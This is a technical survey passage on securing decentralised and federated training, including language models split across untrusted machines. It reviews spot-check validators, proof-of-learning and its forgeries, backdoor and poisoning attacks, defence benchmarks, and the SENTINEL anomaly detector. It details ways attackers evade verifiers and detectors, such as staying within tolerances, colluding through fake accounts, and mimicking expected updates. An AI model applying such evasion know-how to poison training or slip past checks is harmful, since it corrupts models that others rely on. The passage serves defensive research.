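Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined spot checks with a limit on the damage per round. Their system has no trusted server, and every participant holds the full, public training data. A training step works as follows:

1. A public random seed assigns each participant a batch of examples. The participant computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, so it cannot change the gradient later without others noticing.
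2. The participants divide the gradients into slices. Each participant combines everyone's values for one slice by centred clipping and sends out the result.
3. Together, they generate a random number that attackers can neither predict nor influence, and use it to test whether each slice was combined correctly.
4. The random number also picks the validators and the participants they check. Each validator recomputes one participant's gradient instead of contributing its own to the next step.
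5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else recomputes that gradient too. They ban the accused participant if the report is true and the validator if it is false.

Some violations leave no proof, such as when one participant fails to send its data to another. In such cases, a participant can expel another only by leaving as well. If seven of 16 participants are malicious and one of them uses this rule against an honest participant, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share.

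Gorbunov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with these 16 participants. The seven attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator would check a particular attacker was about 4% (9/16 × 1/15). The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, accuracy recovered from every attack except that of Baruch and colleagues, which required two validators. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by only 0.6%, from 93.5%. Attackers who cheated only in every tenth step lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at their peak, and one validator was enough to counter them.

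The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 64 machines, 31 of them (48%) malicious. With four validators per step, the system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150. This is impressive for such a large malicious share, but the researchers ran each of the two attacks only once and left out Baruch and colleagues' attack. They also measured recovery only in ordinary performance and did not test whether a backdoor planted before the bans would have survived.

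For open membership, they propose that newcomers compute gradients whose hashes go into a public record, while the others leave those gradients out of the average. A newcomer becomes trusted after T successful checks by randomly chosen validators, and one missing or false entry leads to a ban. If n participants use k validators per step and a share δ is malicious, this takes about

T · n / (k(1 − δ))

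steps, counting only checks by honest validators. With T = 10, 64 participants, four validators and a malicious share of a quarter, the formula gives about 213 steps.

Splitting one machine between two accounts does not help the attacker. If each account computes half of its gradients and invents the rest, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. However, malicious validators can approve each other without doing any work, which frees some computing power for more accounts. The attacker's share of computing power must therefore stay somewhat below one half.

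The researchers recommend making probation long enough for the model to recover from an attack before banned attackers can return. In their experiments, a tenth of total training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. But their convergence proofs cover only a fixed list of participants, and they call the rules for newcomers a heuristic. They also acknowledge that bans are never final in an open run, because anyone can return by completing probation again.

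### Recomputing work on different hardware

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines get exactly the same numbers. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics cards may add the same numbers in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but any difference changes the hash completely.

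*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) handles this by allowing a tolerance. A participant saves the model's parameters every k steps and records which examples it used. A verifier picks some of the saved models, repeats the next k steps from each and accepts the work if each result is within a distance δ of the next saved model. To save time, it checks only the largest changes between saved models in each pass through the data, because honest changes tend to be small and a forged record is likely to contain jumps. If a pass has 1,000 steps and the verifier repeats five stretches of ten steps, it redoes 5% of the work.

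Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training. Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. In their attack, the forger invents a series of models that leads to the final one in steps smaller than δ, then alters the training examples so that training on them barely changes the model. The verifier's result therefore stays within δ of the next invented model.

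Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery depended on a loose tolerance, which the verifier could tighten. But they also found forgeries that needed less computation and were harder to prevent. Since the verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can make those genuine and fake the smaller ones. If the verifier checked random steps instead, the forger couldn't predict which ones to make genuine, but the verifier would usually miss a single fake step.

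Setting the tolerance is harder, because a verifier needs to know how much honest results can differ at each point in training, and no theory yet predicts this. Fang and colleagues proposed a threshold that scales with the size of the update, which stopped the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove it optimal. They concluded that a provably robust version would need a better understanding of how deep networks train. An attacker who wants to damage the model may not care about saving computation, and can hide a small harmful change within the tolerance.

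### Settling disputes with a referee

The alternative is to make different machines produce identical results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by training at higher precision than needed, rounding the intermediate results and sharing the rounding decisions with the auditor. This method reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics card for models of up to 117 million parameters. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of operations on every card.

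Verde gives the same job to at least two participants and compares their results. If the results differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement. Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps:

1. Both participants send hashes of 20 evenly spaced saved models. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The participants repeat those 400 steps, sending 20 new hashes. This narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one.
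3. For that step, both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs.
4. The referee computes that single operation and rejects the result of whoever got it wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, and the participants repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee accepts the right result if at least one participant did the job honestly, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority.

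Sybils can defeat even this requirement, because one party that holds both accounts can return the same wrong result twice without causing a dispute. If the organiser picks two accounts at random, this happens in about 1% of jobs when a tenth of all accounts are malicious and in about 25% when half are. A third copy of each job lowers these figures to 0.1% and 12.5% but adds another full computation.

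### Checking generated text

Checking takes less computation when outsiders generate text, as in INTELLECT-2, instead of computing updates. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole text can process all the tokens together. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses this in a scheme where the contributor sends a short code computed from the model's intermediate results. The verifier runs the text through the model and compares its own results with the code. Unlike an ordinary hash, the code still matches when different graphics cards produce slightly different numbers.

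In tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. A text of 1,000 tokens requires a code of about 8 kilobytes. The costs of the main methods differ considerably:

| Method | Main cost | Differences between graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Random validators | 1/16 to 1/8 of participants' computing power in the experiments | Honest results must match exactly |
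| Proof-of-learning | Storage of many saved models, plus repetition of selected steps | Tolerance |
| Verde | At least two full computations, each about 60% slower with RepOps in a test on a model with about a billion parameters | Fixed order of operations |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a check that is much faster than generation | Tolerance |

Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would avoid both the tolerance and the duplicate work. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. Producing one for a single training step of a small network took about 15 minutes.

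### Correct work with harmful data

All these methods can show at most that a participant ran the prescribed computation, so an attacker who only poisons its own data still passes. Fung and colleagues make the same point about trusted hardware, which protects a program from tampering but accepts whatever data its owner supplies.

In Gorbunov and colleagues' system, participants cannot choose their examples, so the remaining risk lies in the shared dataset. If someone has planted harmful pages in a public collection of text, honest participants will compute harmful gradients from them and honest validators will approve the results. When contributors generate the training text themselves, one could produce a hundred answers with the right model and submit the one most likely to teach it something harmful. TOPLOC would correctly confirm that the answer came from that model.

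Recomputation also requires access to the data. Jia and colleagues let participants publish only hashes of their examples at first, but the verifier must still see the examples it checks. This is suitable for volunteers who contribute computing power to train on public text, but hospitals that collaborate because they cannot share their scans would have to show those scans to the verifier.

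## Simulated attacks on federated learning and audits of how they were tested

Most measurements of the harm malicious participants can do come from simulations, in which researchers run all the participants on their own computers and make some of them malicious. Published results range from one participant planting a backdoor to thousands of malicious participants having no visible effect. Much of this spread comes from differences in how many participants researchers made malicious, which data they used and how often the attacker took part.

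### The dispute over backdoors

In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, first circulated in 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested whether a few participants could plant a backdoor when the server averages the updates. Their attacker trains a copy of the model that contains the backdoor, then enlarges the resulting update so that it survives the averaging. If each of n participants has a weight of 1/n and the server's learning rate is η, the attacker multiplies its update by n/η, which is ten for ten participants and η = 1. Late in training, when honest updates are small, this makes the new shared model almost identical to the attacker's copy. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on a model that predicts the next word. In a related test, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tried to make the model misclassify only one chosen input, and a single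 malicious participant succeeded every time.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) tested norm clipping as a defense against enlarged updates. The server shortens any update longer than a limit M to length M. This weakened the backdoor without harming ordinary performance. Suppose the attacker needs to move the model a distance of 5. Without clipping, one round is enough. With clipping, ten participants, η = 1 and M = 1, a malicious update moves the model by at most 0.1, so the attacker needs at least 50 such updates, and honest training may undo part of the shift between them.

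Wang and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors that honest training is unlikely to undo, because they use inputs that honest participants hardly ever have. One example was digits from historical Swedish records, used against a classifier trained on modern handwriting. One version of the attack also kept the malicious model close enough to the shared one that clipping did not stop it. Clipping limits the damage per round, so the outcome now depended on how many malicious participants an operator should expect and how often they would take part.

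### Damage at plausible shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues addressed that question for untargeted attacks on services that run on phones. They tested the malicious shares they consider plausible, 0.1% for poisoned data and 0.01% for false updates from hacked devices. Their simulations had 34,000 participants for FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records). The server picked 25 or 50 of them per round and averaged their updates without any check:

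| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% malicious | False updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because another part of the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates, instead of 2 and 10. The last column is also hard to interpret for CIFAR-10, since 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of one participant.

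Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even a plain average is highly robust in practice, and they credit random selection, because in many rounds the server picks no malicious participant. For false updates, this conclusion depends heavily on how they measured damage. Against a plain average, their attacker multiplies its update by a number as large as 10²⁰, and one such update prevents any further learning. In the FEMNIST test, the server made 50 picks in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants were malicious, it would pick one two or three times on average, and only about one run in ten would avoid them. The reported losses in accuracy can still be small because they compare the highest accuracy reached in any round, including the rounds before the model was ruined. An operator could go back to a saved copy from before the attack, but would lose the rest of the training unless the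 server also began to check updates. The result would also vary with when the server first picked an attacker, which may be why the paper gives two different losses.

The evidence is stronger for servers that do check updates. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point at the plausible shares of malicious participants. Most lowered it by less than one point even when 1% of participants were malicious. In a longer test, 0.1% of participants sent false updates over 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two rules.

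Clipping did about as well as the more elaborate rules with much less computation. The server only has to measure the length of each update, whereas MultiKrum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates if 5,000 phones took part in a round. When nobody attacked, clipping left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.6%, while Krum reduced it to 46.9%.

In these tests, each attacker who poisoned data could also use 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while honest participants had about 20 to 50 examples each. The damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible when each attacker had at most 100 times as many examples as an honest participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of examples per participant. This works against attackers who tamper only with data, because the phone's own software can enforce the limit.

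They also simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round. Mislabelled data had no effect, even when updates were combined by plain averaging. They did not test false updates in this setting because they think it unlikely that anyone would break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software, or that a member would risk breaching its contract. That reasoning depends on incentives, so it gives little assurance to a group whose members have reasons to harm each other.

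None of these results covers backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that attackers can use mislabelled data to plant a backdoor despite leading defences, even though the same kind of tampering barely affects overall accuracy.

### Six pitfalls in papers on defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, the data and the measures for testing it. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues and identified six pitfalls in these choices:

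| Pitfall | How common it was | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% used MNIST | The attack may fail because the task is easy |
| Similar data for all participants | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more than they would among heterogeneous ones |
| Slow training methods | About 40% | A longer run gives the attacker more rounds |
| Small groups only | 76% did not test large groups of devices | The tests leave out costs and participants who appear only occasionally |
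| Simple attacks | About 40% | The attacker makes no attempt to evade the defence |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% did not report results for each participant | An average can hide the participants for whom the model fails |

The survey's figure for MNIST is ambiguous. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers used only MNIST, but according to the main text, MNIST made up 30% of the works. Either way, the survey found that researchers relied almost entirely on image classification, although many current systems process language.

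Slow training can make a defence look worse as well as better. An earlier study trained with one gradient step per round for 2,000 rounds and found that an attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues let participants take several local steps, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same type of attack reduced this only to 96%. The slow method exaggerated the damage, so a defence that repairs damaged models also had much more to repair.

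Having a large number of users can also change the result. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, picking 50 users per round. The attack did substantial damage when 20% of users were malicious but none below 2%, even with plain averaging. That result applies only to the particular attack they tested. At 2%, almost two thirds of rounds would include at least one malicious user, who could set the average to any value by sending a large enough update.

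### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, usually with 20% of participants malicious. Their main attack, Stat-Opt, pushes the malicious updates against the average direction of the honest ones, as far as the aggregation rule allows.

With the trimmed mean, the attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but the drop reached about 50% on CIFAR-10. To isolate the effect of heterogeneous data, the researchers used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. As they made the participants' data less alike, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack, which searches for the most harmful acceptable update in each round, reduced accuracy to 51%.

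The method of dividing the data also mattered. A popular alternative sorts participants into groups and gives everyone in a group similar data. Even at this method's most uneven setting, accuracy under Stat-Opt stayed at 75%. Two papers could therefore test the same rule on heterogeneous data and reach quite different conclusions.

Overall accuracy did not show all of the damage. On FEMNIST, the attack reduced it from 82% to 66%, and most individual participants were below 66%. In another test, the researchers removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% with balanced data, but the average across classes was only 27%. Accuracy fell much less on the one common class than on the others, and that class counted most toward the overall figure.

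The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each participant's next update from its previous update and the latest change in the shared model. It then scores each participant by how far the real update is from the prediction, sorts participants into two groups by their recent scores, and removes the group with the higher scores. Against Stat-Opt, it detected every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest participants, but it detected none on FEMNIST, where each person's handwriting differs.

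Khan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. Malicious participants compute the update that the server expects from them and deviate from it by a distance typical of ordinary updates. With 20% of participants malicious, the error rates were:

| Data | One step per round: attackers missed | One step per round: honest participants removed | Several steps per round: attackers missed | Several steps per round: honest participants removed |
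|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The detector could make matters worse by removing honest participants. On MNIST with one step per round, it would remove 36 of 80 honest participants and none of 20 malicious ones, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%. However, the table's error rates don't measure the damage done by undetected attackers, which may be small in any one round because their updates are so close to the server's prediction.

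The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. After removing the attackers, it replays the training, estimating most honest updates from the stored ones and only occasionally asking participants for exact updates. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, one point below the original. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models remained 11 and 19 points below their originals.

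Retraining from scratch was sometimes more accurate than using FedRecover. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with exact updates in a fifth of the rounds, while ordinary training from scratch with the same number of exact updates reached about 80%. Storing the updates for one run on MNIST took about 200 gigabytes, and larger models or more participants would require more. FedRecover also depends on another method to identify the attackers. When that method missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest participants, accuracy recovered only to 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

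Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover unsuitable for phones, because both need a history of updates from each participant and phones take part only occasionally. The team re-examined only three of the 50 defences, mostly with a share of malicious participants far above what they consider practical for phones. Their retests show that the original conclusions depended on the set-up, but not how many of the other 47 defences would fail.

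### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Comparing defences requires testing them all in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, FLPoison, in 2025. They describe it in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a different paper from the survey of colluding attackers with the same short title. They tested every combination of 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and heterogeneous data and with two training methods, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every participant took part in every round.

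The table gives averages over both training methods and both kinds of data. The first two columns show ordinary accuracy under eight untargeted attacks. The last column shows the success rate of seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, so lower figures are better there.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Targeted attack success on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
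| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

FLTrust did best in all three columns. Its server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's. A group of hospitals may be unable to give its server such a dataset. FLAME does not need one because it instead groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise.

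Norm clipping helped against untargeted attacks but hardly reduced the success of targeted ones. This result supports Wang and colleagues in the early dispute, although a lower clipping limit, which would also weaken some honest updates, might have worked better. The benchmark also suggests that enlarging updates, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, is often a poor strategy. On MNIST, their attack succeeded 58% of the time on average and reduced ordinary accuracy to 70%. A simpler backdoor attack, which trained on altered pictures without enlarging updates, succeeded 73% of the time and left accuracy at 94%.

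Heterogeneous data made many untargeted attacks much stronger. The MinMax attack sends updates that are no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. With one step per round on MNIST, average accuracy under this attack was 87% when participants had similar data and 28% when they did not. MNIST is therefore not always as easy a test as it was in Khan and colleagues' experiment with the trimmed mean. *SoK* concludes that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data.

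The benchmark also complicates the advice to avoid simple attacks. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across all defences was 71% without an attack, 50% under random noise and 70% under Baruch and colleagues' more sophisticated attack. Noise does a lot of damage to defences that fail to remove large outliers, which lowers the average. The formula that sets the size of Baruch and colleagues' malicious changes also gave values too small for this task. According to *SoK*, the attack needs manual tuning, which a determined attacker could do.

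Average performance across attacks is a poor guide for choosing a defence. A defence that stops 14 attacks and fails completely against a fifteenth would have a good average, but an attacker who knows the defence would use the fifteenth.

### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

While *SoK* assumes that every participant is always present, Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with random selection, uneven devices and unreliable connections. They argue that there are three gaps between research and practice:

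- Threat models. Researchers often assume that attackers take part in every round, make up 20% to 50% of participants, or know the honest updates.
- Evaluation. Tests often use simple image data, identical devices and reliable connections. They may also include elaborate defences that operators do not use. Of the 14 software platforms that the paper lists, only three offer a robust aggregation rule.
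- Metrics. Researchers often report a backdoor's success only in the final round, without showing whether it is stable or harms ordinary accuracy.

Their test system, TFLlib, therefore reports the average and standard deviation, over the last 10% of rounds, of a backdoor's success, accuracy on ordinary inputs and, in untargeted attacks, the loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested up to six backdoor attacks, with between 1% and 10% of 100 participants malicious. The server picked ten participants at random per round and averaged their updates without any defence. Under ideal conditions, participants had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, and several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under what the researchers call practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data:

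- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, IMDB film reviews and AG News articles, several attacks still had high success rates. The stronger attacks on text did little harm to ordinary accuracy.
- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the attack with unusual inputs by Wang and colleagues worked consistently and with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Three other attacks had much lower success rates at every malicious share.
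- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several participants was effective only at some malicious shares. Enlarged updates were largely ineffective.
- On FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and both sets of records, success often fluctuated strongly between rounds, even for attacks with a high average.

More attackers did not always produce a more successful backdoor. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to random selection and partly to heterogeneity. But the settings they list for the ideal and practical tests differ only in heterogeneity, so the comparison can't show how much random selection contributed. They also report no results for untargeted attacks. Their conclusion that research overstates the risk is therefore best supported for backdoors on some kinds of data, especially records, although the results for text are less reassuring.

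### How much random selection protects

Chen and colleagues' figure of 71 malicious participants out of 100, for a 99% chance of holding at least four of the ten places in a round, treats the picks as independent, so the server could pick the same participant twice. A server would normally pick ten different participants. If m of the 100 are malicious, the probability is then

P(at least 4) = Σₖ C(m, k) · C(100 − m, 10 − k) / C(100, 10), for k from 4 to 10

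where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With m = 68 this gives 98.9%, and with m = 69 it gives 99.1%, so the attacker needs 69.

The small correction matters less than the choice of a 99% chance in every round, which many attackers don't need. Over 500 rounds, the same formula gives:

| Malicious participants out of 100 | Chance of at least four places in one round | Expected number of such rounds in 500 |
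|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 4 |
| 20 | 11% | 55 |
| 40 | 63% | 313 |
| 69 | 99.1% | 495 |

An attacker who controls only ten participants would hold four places in about four rounds of the run. This may be enough for an attack that replaces the model in one round, but not for one that needs four places in every round.

Chen and colleagues' figure of 1 in 100,000 for taking part in five rounds in a row applies only to one particular participant. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 participants, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will take part in a given round, and a 13% chance that this will happen in five given rounds in a row. Even a single malicious participant would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds.

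These calculations assume a fixed list of members and a server that picks from it at random, but an open run may have neither. An attacker who can add accounts can raise its share of the membership and therefore its chance of selection. For example, 210 fake accounts alongside 90 honest participants would make up 70% of the membership. Selection may also depend on performance. In the 2025 system of Lidin and colleagues, only the fifteen highest-ranked participants count, so an attacker who earned a high rank could hold a place for many rounds in a row.

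The shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible also depend on how hard it is to break into other people's phones, but attackers in an open run can bring their own machines. One of the 330 machines in *Agora* would be 0.3% of the total, three times the limit for poisoned data and thirty times the limit for false updates. *Agora*'s operator checked each machine's software, which makes false updates harder to send, but a run without such a check would have no comparable barrier.

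Hardware requirements can limit an attacker's share of the places in a run, but they protect small runs less. In a run like the one expected for Covenant-72B, with only 20 participants who each bring eight high-end chips, an attacker could hold 15% of the places with three accounts and 24 chips.

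## Experiments on language models split across untrusted machines

In all the federated learning tests, each participant trains a whole model and sends a complete update, which the server can compare with the others. When participants hold pipeline stages instead, a false output goes straight to the next participant, and the median and similar aggregation rules can't filter it out. Other participants may hold copies of the same stage, but they are processing different text, so even their correct outputs differ.

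An error can also go undetected until several stages after it was introduced. Suppose each of four stages doubles its input, so 1 should become 2, 4, 8 and then 16. If the second participant maliciously sends 4.4 instead of 4, the third sends 8.8 and the fourth sends 17.6. If the operator tolerates deviations of up to 1 after each stage, only the fourth participant exceeds the limit, although it did its work correctly. In training, the last stage then computes the loss from false values, so honest participants in every stage, including earlier ones, receive misleading gradients and change their parameters in the wrong direction.

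### Recomputing a neighbour's work

In *Position*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a single malicious stage. They fine-tuned two existing language models (trained them further on new text), splitting each model across six machines. The first and last machines were trusted because they handle the training text and compute the loss. The malicious participant either reversed the signs of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7.

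The researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next token from 30 equally likely ones. At the higher attack rate, perplexity rose in every test, to between 1.8 and 87 times its normal value. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on scientific abstracts, perplexity rose from 35 to 843 with reversed activations and to 275 with noisy gradients.

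At the lower attack rate, the attacked model unexpectedly had a lower perplexity than the unattacked one in seven of twelve tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had trained for too long and overfitted, meaning they had learned their training text too closely. If so, the baseline was poor, and the tests show little about the harm from occasional tampering.

In their defence, each participant also stores a copy of the preceding stage's layers and uses it to recompute that stage's output. A trusted server relays all the data, so a malicious participant cannot show its checker a false input that matches its false output. If the results differ, the checker raises an alarm. Either participant could be at fault, because the checker may be lying about an honest neighbour. The server therefore skips both stages for that training step and continues with the rest of the model.

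Lu and colleagues argue from the design that this method detects every false output. Their experiments do not measure detection separately. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious. If one party held two consecutive stages, the second could approve the first's false outputs. A malicious checker could also raise false alarms at every step and keep an honest neighbour out of the training. As with other kinds of recomputation, a real system would have to handle rounding differences between graphics cards.

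The method also needs more graphics memory and slows training, as Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) concede in an earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that full duplication halves a system's speed.

### How SENTINEL judges a participant

Dolatabadi and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research designed SENTINEL to avoid this duplication. Its trusted checkers receive all the data that passes between stages, but they recompute nothing and only test whether each participant's output looks statistically normal. An ordinary processor can do this. At the cloud prices in the paper, a checker costs $0.15 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a participant's machine with a graphics card.

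For each stage, a checker keeps a running average of the activations:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)h̄ₜ

where h̄ₜ is the average output of the stage's unflagged participants in step t. With β = 0.9, the running average mostly reflects the last ten steps or so. The checker keeps a similar average for the gradients that travel back, with β = 0.8. It then compares each participant's output with the running average in four ways:

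- The mean absolute difference averages the gaps between corresponding values.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales both sets of values to the same average and spread, so it responds to their pattern and ignores their overall size.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of values whose sign differs from that of the running average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the values onto random directions and compares how they are distributed there.

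Suppose the running average is (2, −1, 3, 1). A participant who sends (2, 1, 3, 1) has a mean absolute difference of 0.5 and a sign flip ratio of 25%. One who sends (4, −2, 6, 2) has a mean absolute difference of 1.75, but no flipped signs and a normalised distance of zero. The system flags a participant if any of the four measures is abnormal.

Even honest outputs differ from the running average, because every piece of text produces different activations. SENTINEL therefore looks for distances that are unusual for an honest participant. From the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps, it computes the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide them into four equal groups. It flags a new distance Γ if

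|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, SENTINEL accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It would also flag a participant who sent back the running average, because a distance of zero is below 0.7. SENTINEL adjusts k until only a chosen share of past distances falls outside the range. In the main experiments, this share was 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients. Newly accepted distances enter the history, which lets the range follow normal changes during training but might also let participants who deviate slightly widen it.

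SENTINEL needs a warm-up period in which every participant is honest to collect its first distances. Dolatabadi and colleagues used a warm-up of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the total in most of their runs. They suggest that an operator could complete this phase on its own machines before admitting outsiders.

Each flag counts towards a ban, though SENTINEL tolerates occasional violations. After a flag, the checkers replace the affected gradients with the running average but keep passing data along, so the participant doesn't notice. If more than half of a stage's participants look abnormal at once, SENTINEL treats this as a change in training and clears all the flags. This protects honest participants from being flagged all at once, but attackers who held most of a stage could use the rule to escape detection.

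### Results with 128 participants

In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch for 5,000 steps. It had 16 stages with eight participants each, simulated on a few servers. Two of the eight were malicious in each stage that attackers could enter, but the first stage and the last two were entirely honest. The table shows a selection of the results on a collection of web text called C4:

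| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations replaced by noise with a normal average | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Signs of 1% of activation values flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.17 | 3.95 | 79% |
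| Signs of all gradient values reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL performed best against the noise attack on activations. The attack raised perplexity from 46 to about 2,170 without protection, but perplexity stayed at 46 with SENTINEL, which banned each attacker after six or seven steps on average.

SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who flipped gradient signs on C4 and on a second dataset. On a third, it caught 17% of the attackers who flipped 1% of the signs, but only 12% of the participants it flagged were malicious. This is probably because a gradient value is positive about as often as it is negative, so its running average is close to zero. If the average is 0 and the honest value is 0.3, a false value of −0.3 is just as far from the average. About half of the honest signs would already differ from those of the running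 average, and flipping a random 1% of them would leave this share at about half. Activations probably keep their signs more consistently, which would explain why SENTINEL easily detected the same change to activations.

An undetected attack left the model with a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means a perplexity of 54 instead of 46, an increase of almost 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as negligible, but in a separate test, training an unattacked model for six times as long lowered its loss by only 0.47, and the attack's increase of 0.17 is more than a third of that. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the loss had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 in five repetitions of two other attacks.

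Another experiment tested SENTINEL against participants who used different attacks in the same run. Three of the eight participants were malicious in each of the 13 stages open to attackers. SENTINEL caught 92% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.83, but 16% of the participants it flagged were honest. These percentages correspond to 36 of 39 attackers and seven of 65 honest participants. SENTINEL flagged nobody when there was no attack, so the false positives were probably side effects of the attacks.

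The mixed test also shows why SENTINEL needs several measures. The loss was 3.88 with the mean absolute difference alone and above 6 with any one of the others. The running average also matters. In another test, when the researchers compared participants only with their current average, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but 77% of the participants it flagged were honest and the loss reached 6.25.

### Larger runs and coordinated attackers

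The results were weaker in larger runs, for which the researchers did less tuning. Three of every eight participants were malicious in the stages open to attackers:

- With 256 participants and the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught only 26% of the attackers who added noise to their genuine activations. The loss was 3.98, compared with about 3.90 under most other attacks. The paper gives no unattacked result for this set-up.
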